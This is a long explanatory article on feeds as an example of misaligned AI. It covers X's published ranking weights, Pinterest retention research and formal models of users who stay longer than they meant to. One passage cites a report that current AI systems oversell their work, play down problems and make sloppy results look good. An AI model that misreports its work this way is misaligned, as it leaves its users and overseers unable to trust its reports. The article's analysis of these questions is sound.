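# Social media feeds as an analogy for misaligned AI

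## What does the comparison between social media feeds and misaligned AI claim?

A social media feed is the personalised, continuously refilled list of posts or videos that an app such as TikTok, Instagram or YouTube shows its users. Software called a recommender system selects and orders the items. On the large platforms it uses machine learning, so it counts as artificial intelligence (AI) in the ordinary sense. Since at least 2019, some AI researchers and executives have used feeds as an example of misaligned AI. An AI system is misaligned with a given party if it doesn't act as that party wants.

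In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman writes that social media feeds "are an example of misaligned AI". He says their algorithms are superb at keeping people scrolling and clearly understand users' short-term preferences, but work "by exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". He makes the remark in parentheses while arguing that the industry should solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. For Altman, solving alignment means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term".

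Altman had already posted a blunter version on Twitter (now X) by May 2025: "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs". In the essay, he leaves out the claim that feeds came first. He makes the point about scale in a separate passage about ChatGPT, where he warns that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm.

Altman's example illustrates the "over the long-term" part of his definition but not the "collectively" part. It concerns one person whose inclination tonight conflicts with their own considered view, whereas the definition concerns what "we" want collectively. A feed could leave each user content with their own evening and still damage something they share, such as public debate.

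### Ten minutes that become an hour

A man opens a video app in bed at eleven, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at midnight. His long-term preference is how he wants himself to act when he plans ahead or looks back. At eleven he wanted to watch for ten minutes, and at breakfast he wishes he had stopped then. His short-term preference is what he is inclined to do at the moment of choice, which each time was to watch one more clip. If the clips run for twenty seconds, he made that choice about 150 times after his ten minutes were up. This gap between what he planned and what he did is a self-control problem.

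The app records sixty minutes of viewing, a few likes, perhaps a reply, and another visit the next night, but not the man's plan to watch for ten minutes. Behaviour of this kind is called engagement. Inferring what he wants from it requires the assumption that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. On that assumption, he wanted an hour of videos, and his talk of ten minutes counts for little. Ziv Epstein, an MIT researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*, thinks that platforms in effect treat engagement as equal to values, and that "it's not that simple".

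The problem predates phones. Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) opens with a customer who sits down in a diner at seven in the morning after a run and, halfway through the menu, starts looking at the cake case. If the customer orders cake, the choice is genuine, but it is a poor guide to the breakfast they had in mind before the run. An owner who had only the receipts to go by would move the cake case nearer the door.

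There is a real case for relying on revealed preference, though. People often claim more elevated tastes than they have, and an hour of videos isn't always a lapse. A train passenger may plan to watch for an hour, do so, and be glad of it. The passenger's viewing record could be identical to that of the man in bed, so neither a critic nor the platform can tell from the record alone whether the hour was a failure or a success.

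Altman's standard is the user's own judgment of what they want in the long term, whether or not it is wholesome. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. In *Sora 2*, the post that announced it, Altman promised to help users with their long-term goals, such as getting fit or starting a business. He added that if someone truly just wants "to doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help with that too, since it did not want to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent.

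### Why anyone would optimise the wrong thing

The same post contains the closest Altman has come to offering a test of long-term preference. He said that most users, looking back on the past six months, should feel that their life is better than it would have been without Sora. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would withdraw the service. He had a bad outcome in mind, which he described as an "RL-optimized slop feed". RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

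The six-month test is a clear enough goal for a feed, but it is nearly useless for choosing the next video. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, made this objection in *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* (2025). He points out that by the time the result is known, the product has changed, and nobody can tell which of the thousands of clips helped and which did harm. A company therefore relies on measures available within seconds or days. The signals that OpenAI listed for the Sora feed included views, likes, comments, remixes (users' own variations on a video), the accounts a user followed and, unless the user switched this off, their ChatGPT history. Mowshowitz thought the list looked much like those of other apps. He also recalls that Elon Musk once spoke of maximising "unregretted user minutes" on Twitter, and that the word "unregretted" later disappeared.

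A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users care about. Feeds usually optimise engagement, and some versions of it are surely better than others. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes ranking that favours "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling", which would at least stop a feed from scoring well just by keeping users scrolling. But remixing a video is also recorded behaviour, so it is still a proxy, and a user may regret an hour of remixing as much as an hour of watching.

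OpenAI announced the end of the Sora app in March 2026, just under six months after its launch, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). No member of the public could yet apply Sora's own test by looking back on six months of use. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. That figure is a kind of engagement data, and it suggests that people were losing interest, but it doesn't show whether those who stayed thought their time was well spent.

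### The argument as a list of premises

Altman's parenthesis is an illustration, and he does not lay out an argument. Spelled out, the reasoning that would make feeds a warning about AI in general goes roughly like this:

1. Feeds optimise engagement.
2. Engagement tracks users' short-term preferences.
3. Users' short-term preferences conflict with their long-term preferences.
4. Optimisation for engagement exploits that conflict: it favours whatever makes the short-term preference win.
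5. More capable AI systems, if developers train them on proxy objectives, would fail people in the same way.

Whether feeds optimise engagement is a factual question about particular companies, and engineers' descriptions of their systems can largely settle it. Engagement tracks short-term preference less closely than it seems to, because angry replies and taps on misleading headlines count as engagement but don't show that users liked what they got. The period over which a company measures engagement also matters. A company has very little reason to care about users' regret if it measures minutes per session, but some reason if it measures return visits over a year, because someone who regrets too many evenings on the app may delete it.

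Almost everyone accepts that short-term and long-term preferences sometimes conflict, but the argument depends on them conflicting often and for many users. Otherwise, feeds are misaligned only for a minority. How often they conflict is hard to measure because the platform's records do not include people's plans.

The premise about exploitation doesn't require any engineer to intend it, or the software to have a theory of the brain. Suppose a recommender system can order the man's clips in two ways. With the first, the clips get dull after ten minutes and he stops. The second puts a very strong clip at minute nine, and he stays for the hour. If the score is viewing time, the second ordering scores higher, and a system that adjusts itself towards higher scores will produce more orderings like it. Altman therefore claims more than he needs to when he says that algorithms "clearly understand"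 short-term preferences. His argument does need it to be true that a better recommender system makes matters worse. Better engineering would improve a feed that failed people through clumsiness, but if the score itself is at fault, it will find more clips that keep people watching.

The step to more capable AI is the only one that isn't about feeds, and Altman leaves it to the reader, placing the example next to his definition without further explanation. The step depends mostly on the words "in the same way". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a pattern in present systems that resembles the one in feeds. On difficult tasks, they often oversell their work, play down problems and make sloppy results look good. A system that learned from the approval of people who could not fully check its work might well behave like that, although the behaviour alone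 does not establish the cause. Other arguments about advanced AI concern a different fault. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* considers systems that can carry out research projects that would take many people several years, and argues that training on behaviour cannot precisely specify the goals such a system ends up with. In Altman's example, the feed does pursue the score it was built for, and the fault is in the score. Even if he is right about feeds, that does not show whether a powerful system would pursue its score.

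These writers also use "misaligned" in different senses. Redwood Research describes aligned systems as "genuinely trying to do what they're supposed to do", for instance by following their specification. A recommender system that maximises viewing time because its engineers specified viewing time might count as aligned under that definition, and one can object to calling it misaligned because it serves its owner well. Altman's verdict that feeds are misaligned depends on judging them by the wishes of the user, or of all of us together.

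### The wrong proxy, the exploited weakness and the changed want

People who call feeds misaligned may have any of three complaints in mind, and often slide from one to another within a paragraph.

The mildest claim is that engagement is the wrong proxy for what users want. This can be true even when users have full self-control. Suppose a woman wants to see a friend's wedding photographs and has to scroll past forty videos to reach them. Her viewing time goes up and she is worse served, but she never loses control, and she is as annoyed while scrolling as she is afterwards.

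Altman makes the stronger claim that the system exploits a weakness in the brain that lets short-term preferences override long-term ones. If he is right, engagement is also a bad proxy for long-term preferences, so he has to accept both complaints. The man in bed fits this description, and it matters that his wants don't change. The next night, he again means to stop after ten minutes.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2019 that feeds change what people want in order to make them more predictable, which is called a preference shift. If this had happened to the man in bed, after a year he would plan on an hour every night and not regret it. This fits poorly with the list of premises, because Altman's complaint needs a long-term preference that stays the same while the feed works against it. If the feed changes the long-term preference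 too, the conflict he describes fades, and the user looks well served by ordinary measures. Both complaints could still be true of different people, or of one person at different times.

Different evidence would also count for or against each. To find out whether the proxy is wrong, researchers can rank the same posts by predicted engagement and by stated preference (what users say they want when asked), then check how much the two lists differ and which one users rate more highly. If the lists mostly agreed, that would count against the complaint.

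That comparison cannot show exploitation. To show it, researchers need to record people's plans before they open the app and compare them with what they then do. It also helps to know whether people will accept a limit on their own use, or even pay for one. Regret in a survey is weaker evidence, because people may criticise themselves for watching an hour of videos only because they think they should. The comparison with AI also requires evidence that the learning algorithm contributes to the gap between plans and behaviour, since slot machines and open bags of crisps also keep people going longer than they intended without one. To test this, researchers could give random groups of users different rankings inside the same app and check whether the gap grows as the ranking gets better at holding attention. If the gap stayed the same, the cause would be the endless scroll or the autoplay rather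 than the recommender system.

A preference shift is the hardest of the three to detect. Researchers would have to measure what people want, assign them feeds at random, and measure again some time after removing the feeds. They would also have to separate new wants from new information, since a person who discovers a cookery channel and keeps watching it may always have liked cookery. Russell's version also requires that the shift makes people easier to predict and that the system selects items because they have this effect. Altman's six-month test would not detect the shift, because a user whose wants had moved to match the feed would look back and sincerely report that the six months had gone well.

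## How does a feed decide what to show?

X has published much of the code behind its main feed, so outsiders can check whether that feed optimises engagement. It withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, examined Twitter's 2023 release in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and found a standard engagement prediction algorithm "of the kind most major platforms use".

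The documentation that X (2026) published with its May 2026 release describes the steps. When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. One component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches posts from all other accounts. It converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers of the same length, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This method is crude but fast enough to search an enormous pool. A few thousand candidates come through, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and those from blocked or muted accounts.

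A second, heavier model estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, follow or mute its author, and so on. JOPR counts about sixty such predictions. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it learns from what users did in the past. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system. If a user tends to reply to angry posts, the model can learn this from the user's record without an engineer writing a rule for it.

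### The weighted score

The system now has dozens of probabilities for each post and needs a single order. It multiplies each probability by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

This example uses two posts and invented numbers. Post A is a photograph of a friend's dog, and post B is a provocative claim about the local school.

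| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

With a like weight of 1, the school post comes first if the reply weight is 10, and the dog post comes first if it is 1. The order flips at a reply weight of about 2.14. The user and the predictions stay the same, so whoever sets the reply weight decides which post ought to come first. Improving the model would not settle this, because the predictions could already be perfectly accurate.

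X adjusts the scores before it sorts the posts. In the August configuration, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Another step avoids putting similar posts together, even if that means choosing some lower-scoring posts. The system then keeps the top 50, finally filters out things like spam, deleted posts and gore, and shows 35.

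Apart from that step for variety, X's ranker is myopic, meaning that it scores each post on the reaction it is likely to get straight away, without reference to the other candidates. A clip's score doesn't increase for keeping the man in bed watching through the fifty clips that follow. If a feed does learn to place a very strong clip at minute nine, some other part of the process must be responsible.

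Finally, the app logs what the user does, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a loop in which behaviour produces data, data shapes the algorithm, and the algorithm determines what people see and therefore how they behave. The log records reactions only to posts that the system showed, so if the ranker wrongly puts a post in 600th place, nobody sees it and the log contains no evidence of the mistake. X partly remedies this by occasionally lifting a little-seen post from a small account to around 15th or 16th place.

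Such a loop can go wrong even without a sophisticated model. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. Songs that took an early lead stayed visible and extended it. A song could do well in one run and badly in an identical one, and quality was a poor predictor of popularity.

### The weights X has published

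In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a like weighed 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. X's May 2026 documentation gave the formula without the weights, which X added on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists them. The most recent figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model. They date from around the start of December 2026 and have not been officially confirmed.

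| Predicted action | August 2026 | About December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 5 | no figure |
| Reply to an original post, where author and user follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
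| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, X's formula gave a reply ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the first version of the example, so it would also have ranked the school post above the dog post (0.425 to 0.15). If the ordinary reply weight is still 5, the ratio has since fallen to about seven, which doesn't change the order.

The weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes it has already received, according to Antipov's account of an explanation X added to the code on 14 August. X added it after people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so on a typical post the report term takes away less than half of what the like term adds. The report term can still decide a close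 case. If the user had a one in 850 chance of reporting the school post and no chance of reporting the dog post, the dog post would rank higher.

This makes it hard to infer what X values from the weights. The published numbers don't show whether a copied link counts forty times as much as a like because X wants people to share posts, or because so few people copy links that a smaller weight would have little effect on a post's score.

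In 2023 Narayanan was pleased to find that X did not predict whether a user would linger on a post, because people stare at trashy content that they would never choose to share. X now adds 0.004 to a post's score for every second it expects the user to spend on it, so in August 125 seconds counted as much as a like that X was certain the user would give. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that Musk outlined new models in October 2026 to predict viewing time more accurately. Musk, who had once wanted to maximise minutes that users did not regret, also claimed that "user active seconds" were reaching new highs.

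So the first premise, that feeds optimise engagement, is true of X with some qualifications. X lowers a post's score for signs that a user objects to it, and gives up a little engagement for variety and safety. But X's list of predicted actions includes nothing about whether the user will be glad to have seen the post.

### The slower optimiser

Staff, not the ranker, choose the ranker's weights and make product changes such as adding a button or making videos play automatically. They usually decide by A/B test, giving random groups of users different versions of the product and keeping the version that scores better.

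Suppose a team thinks that people would watch more if the next video started automatically. It turns autoplay on for 1% of users, leaves it off for another 1%, and waits three weeks. The autoplay group averages 42 minutes a day and the other group 40, so the team turns autoplay on for everyone. Some of the extra viewing may have come from the man in bed, though nobody on the team intended that. After hundreds of tests like this, the product will have collected many features that raise viewing time, whatever the reason.

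A company's experiments on its feed are also a form of optimisation, though they take weeks and the ranker takes a fraction of a second. They can change things the ranker can't, including notifications, the endless scroll and the ranker's own weights. They can also reward effects over a whole session, which a myopic ranker ignores. If one set of weights happens to produce feeds that people can't put down, a test that measures daily minutes of use will favour it. Critics who say that "the algorithm" keeps people scrolling are therefore partly describing the company's experiments.

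Companies need the experiments because no one can predict a weight's effect from its value alone. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan points out that the posts' reach might have grown by less or more than that, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to them.

The weight for "not interested" looks like it was set by such tuning. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, a change of exactly 10% each time, and then moved in smaller steps to −55.72. This is a guess from the pattern, because Mick records the changes but not what X measured.

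People who post also respond to the weights. When replies count for a lot, they have an incentive to write posts designed to attract replies. X says it now labels such posts and leaves their predicted replies out of the score. Mick could not confirm that the last setting needed for this was turned on.

Some companies have automated part of the staff's job by letting an algorithm pick the weights that best raise a single overriding metric, such as retention (users coming back). The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) gives Google and LinkedIn as examples. The weights on likes and replies are then only a means of raising that metric, so one has to know the metric to know what the feed optimises.

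### Aiming at the return visit

Platforms have a commercial reason to care about return visits, because a user who leaves produces no engagement. A feed optimized for immediate reactions may become repetitive and drive people away.

A platform can use surveys to ask whether a post was worth the user's time, which clicks don't reveal. Few people answer, so the platform has to train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. It can then add that prediction to the weighted sum. Lerman recommends surveys for learning the considered preferences that behaviour doesn't show. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, though JOPR doesn't say whether the answers affect the ranking.

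A platform can measure return visits without a survey, but they are hard to optimise for. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe the problem at Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving images called Pins, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. The signal is sparse and arrives late, and it is hard to tell which of the many Pins a person saw brought them back. Reinforcement learning can handle delayed rewards in principle, but the researchers consider it costly to run and hard to move from one part of the app to another. They looked instead for behaviour within a single visit that predicts later return.

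Researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regulars, using it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A model trained on roughly a thousand measures of a single day's behaviour predicted who would do so moderately well. Given one person who became a regular and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65 to 70% of the time. Saving Pins and following long trails of related Pins predicted regular use. Looking briefly at many subjects also seemed to predict it, but once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen, people who did this were less likely to become regulars.

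They used this to build what they call downstream rewards. One gives a Pin credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, with less credit for later ones. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the values of the next three actions, the credit is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This moves from myopic towards long-horizon optimisation, which chooses items for their total expected reward over many future interactions, although here the horizon is the end of the session. A second reward is negative and applies to Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. A third favours subjects outside a person's usual interests. The first two are added to the weighted sum used for ranking, and an automatic search sets the weights to raise retention while keeping immediate engagement steady.

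In A/B tests, the gains were small but statistically significant. The reward for downloads and screenshots raised "successful sessions" by 0.36% and total time in the app by 0.10%, and weekly users rose by about 0.1%.

At first, the penalty for abandoned Pins applied to any Pin that a person left within one second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among less committed users, whose habits differed from those of core users. A shorter test that reported only the average would not have shown this decline. Wang and colleagues cut the threshold to half a second for the less committed users, and in a month-long test the trends were positive for both groups.

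These rewards are probably better proxies than clicks. Someone who saves a recipe is more likely to have a plan for it than someone who glances at it, and a penalty for instantly abandoned Pins should discourage misleading pictures. But a return visit is still recorded behaviour. People come back out of habit, because a notification arrived, or because their friends are there, and the man in bed comes back every night. Pinterest counts a session as successful if the user does at least one thing from a list that includes searching and merely opening a Pin. Wang and colleagues also count more time in the app as a good result. They found that people whose sessions lasted over twenty minutes returned about 2.7 hours sooner than people with shorter sessions, and they interpret this as part of a chain in which deeper activity leads to longer sessions, which lead to retention. They acknowledge that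 the evidence is observational, and keen users would stay longer and return sooner anyway. Even if the chain is causal, an hour in the app followed by a quick return is what the man in bed complains about at breakfast.

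## How can more engagement leave a user worse off?

People's visits to an app may get longer because the app has improved or because it has become harder to leave. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a small mathematical model of a single visit that allows for both. In the model, a platform that aims only to please its users can still lengthen their visits step by step until the users get nothing out of them.

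They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl and refills it. That would probably be fine if the bowl held salad, but if it held crisps, the guest may have been hoping that somebody would move it out of reach.

### Two systems and one visit

In the model, two systems share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 plans ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants, though this is disputable. The names come from psychology, but here they are only labels for two ways of deciding.

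The user sees one item after another. Four numbers describe the visit:

- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- **W** is the value of what the user would otherwise do in that time, such as sleep.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that system 2 would still benefit from the next one.
- **p** is the chance that an item triggers system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

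If an item triggers system 1, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the user decides whether to stay using system 2, and leaves once they have had enough.

A visit therefore has a wanted part, which lasts until the point where system 2 would stop, and sometimes an overrun. The wanted part always includes one item, and it includes a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each one gives the user value v but takes time that would have been worth W if spent on something else.

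If the last wanted item doesn't trigger system 1, the user leaves at once and there is no overrun. With probability p there is at least one extra item, with probability p² at least two, and p + p² + … equals p/(1 − p). System 2 gets nothing from these items and still loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives:

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

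Users also rely on System 2 to decide whether to open the app. They can foresee staying too long, so they don't open it if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose an item is worth 2 while system 2 is interested, the time spent on it would be worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.8. The wanted part then averages five items.

| p | Wanted items | Overrun | Length of visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
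| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | – | – | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Each item in the overrun makes the visit one item longer and leaves the user one unit worse off. The overrun grows faster as p rises. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 adds one item, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three more.

### Why session length can't settle it

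Now suppose the platform leaves p at zero and finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9. The average visit again grows from five items to ten, but this time the benefit also doubles, from 5 to 10, whereas the ten-item visit in the table had a benefit of zero. A platform that ran A/B tests of both changes and measured only the length of visits would see the same improvement from each.

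Session length can also stay the same when the feed improves, because the formula for length doesn't include v, the value of an item. If v rose from 2 to 3, the benefit would double but visits would still last five items, so the test would show no change.

The problem is worse if the platform can change only p. As long as the user gets any benefit, a slightly higher p makes visits longer, so a platform that maximises visit length has a reason to keep raising it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that visits are longest exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the user quits. The company would see engagement rise with each increase in p until it suddenly collapsed.

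Altman's argument depends on better engineering making the user worse off, as it does in this example. A weaker optimiser might stop at p = 0.5, leaving the user with a benefit of 4. A better one would get closer to p = 5/6, where the benefit is lower.

At p = 0.8, system 2 didn't want four of the nine items in an average visit, so a recommender system that learns from the log will learn partly from those items. Lerman argues that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, especially when there are a great many signals.

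### When both rise together for a while

It would be easy to conclude that moreishness is always bad. But a funny video may be both harder to leave and more enjoyable, even on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore consider a case in which v rises along with p. With v = 2 + p and the other numbers as before, the results are:

| p | Value per item | Length of visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
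| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 14 | 0.5 |

At first, users benefit more as visits get longer. The benefit peaks when p is about 0.55. At 0.8 it is back where it started, although visits are nearly twice as long, and at about 0.905 it reaches zero. A company that tested its first few changes carefully, perhaps with surveys, could correctly find that engagement tracked benefit and then rely on engagement long after it had stopped doing so.

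The benefit can rise only if value increases fast enough with p to make up for the overrun. If v = 2 + αp, α must exceed W(1 − q), which is only 0.2 here. Even with the best available feed, where the benefit peaks, the user watches about 1.2 unwanted items per visit. A platform that tried to eliminate this overuse would make this user worse off.

A longer visit can also leave the user worse off when system 1 plays no part. Raghavan (2022), in his own summary of *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video would be enough, but a series of confusing ones takes longer to teach the same thing. In the model, suppose the clear video is worth 10 and nothing after it is worth watching. The visit lasts one item and the benefit is 9. If the platform offers the series instead, with v = 2 and q = 0.8, the visit lasts five items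 and the benefit is 5. The person has full self-control throughout, like the woman scrolling past forty videos to find the wedding photographs.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest visits is worse for the user than the best feed available, it must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer with less valuable items. These two cases match the complaints about an exploited weakness and a wrong proxy fairly well.

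The proof also shows that maximising engagement is safe when no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.05 of 2, and visits to the user's ideal feed would last five items. Maximising visit length then reduces the user's benefit by at most about 0.6, from roughly 5. Whether maximising engagement harms users therefore depends on the content a platform has to show, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave the real values of p and q as an open empirical question.

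### A platform that means well

In the model so far, the platform tries to make its users as well off as possible, and advertising and profit play no part. But it can see only what users do, so it takes longer visits as a sign of greater benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank someone's feed would have the same problem, because the ranking would have to be based on that person's behaviour alone.

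Profit may matter, but in the model it isn't the whole explanation. Switching to subscriptions or hiring a kinder chief executive wouldn't help unless the platform also changed how it learned what users want. This is relevant to AI because a developer with good intentions could make the same mistake about what users want.

A platform that knows about the problem can check for it by asking people how long they meant to stay. At p = 0.8, people would plan to see five items on average but end up seeing nine. The platform can also survey people after each visit to check whether those who stayed longer got more out of it. With p and q both at 0.8, v at 2 and W at 1, short and long visits bring the same average benefit of 1, so the survey would show no relationship. If p were higher than q and v less than twice W, longer visits would be associated with lower benefit. Even a small survey could help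 a platform decide how much to rely on its click data.

Counting visitors helps too, because people with better things to do leave first. Someone whose time is worth 1.2 elsewhere gets a benefit of 4 at p = 0 but would get −0.8 at p = 0.8, so they stop coming. People whose time is worth 1 still come, and their visits grow from five items to nine. A team that tracks only average session length among active users would see an increase and miss the users who left.

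Design changes can serve as tests of how moreish content is. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with little value and little moreishness. It hardly affects people who are still enjoying themselves, but it gives system 2 a chance to end an overrun, so a large drop in viewing after a reminder suggests that the content is moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it raises p. If autoplay adds much more viewing of celebrity gossip than of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

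Showing a user more suggestions at once makes them more likely to find something good, but also more likely to see one that triggers system 1. If each suggestion has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%. A platform that chooses the number of suggestions to maximize engagement will therefore tend to show too many, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it shows too few.

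### Why not show only worthwhile things?

When some items are tempting but not worth much, recommending the most worthwhile items often fails to solve the problem. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain why in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

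Their model concerns which item a person picks, where Kleinberg and colleagues' concerns how long the person stays. Each option has some enrichment, meaning its real value to the user, and some temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. People choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6, and is choosing between the platform and scrolling through another app:

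| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Good comedy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

The numbers in this example are invented. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the comedy, the user watches it and gets 6. If it also recommends the gossip clip, the user picks the clip instead and gets 2. The best recommendation is the comedy, even though the documentary is more enriching and the clip is more tempting.

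Whether more engagement leaves a user worse off depends on what they would otherwise be doing. For a student who is putting off revision, almost anything on the platform may be worse than studying, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that the platform should then recommend only dull things, or nothing. Few companies would choose to do that, so profit does matter here. In simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, their method did better than recommending by revealed preference or by enrichment alone. They say it suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people consume a post almost as soon as it appears.

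### What the model leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's preferences are fixed. In their model, watching fifty clips tonight doesn't make the user want more tomorrow, so the model can't represent a habit, let alone the preference shift that Russell describes. They distinguish moreishness from addiction because, in economists' models of addiction, past consumption changes how much a person gets from consuming or abstaining later.

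They also assume that items are independent draws from the same pool and that the platform doesn't adjust them during the visit. Under these assumptions, the platform can make the feed more or less moreish overall, but it can't hold back a very strong clip until minute nine.

The strangest assumption is that users foresee their own lapses. They must correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them on average, though they don't need to know p and q. A more engaging feed can therefore leave them worse off than a less engaging one, but not worse off on average than having no feed, because they would then stop using it.

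The man in bed wants about 30 clips and watches about 150 more. If he foresaw this, he would open the app only if each wanted clip was worth at least six times as much to him as the sleep he lost by watching one clip. Perhaps it is, but it seems more likely that he expects to stop after ten minutes and is wrong every night. In the original example, someone who believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 would expect to gain 1 from each visit but would lose 4. They would keep visiting, so the platform wouldn't get the warning that a sudden exit provides.

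In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) object to models in which users either visit or quit altogether. In their model, each visit makes another more likely for a while. This effect fades quickly if the visit only left the user wanting more, and slowly if it was useful. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the timing of return visits is enough to separate the two effects, so a platform could learn what benefits users without asking them.

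This gives a better reason to track return visits than the commercial one, but it relies heavily on the assumption that impulsive returns fade quickly. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data they generated themselves. They also leave out long-term addictive behaviour, where people may come back regardless of how the last visit went.

### What it costs to teach the feed

People can accept a feed, quit it, or skip items in the hope that the algorithm will stop showing them similar ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, October 2025) calculates when skipping is worth the effort.

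In Shirali's model, system 2 determines whether a user starts an item, and system 1 determines how long the user stays on it. Users settle on a policy for accepting or refusing items, and the algorithm responds in the way that maximises engagement given that policy. It starts with an estimate of how common each type of user is, then updates its estimate of a particular user's type after each acceptance or refusal.

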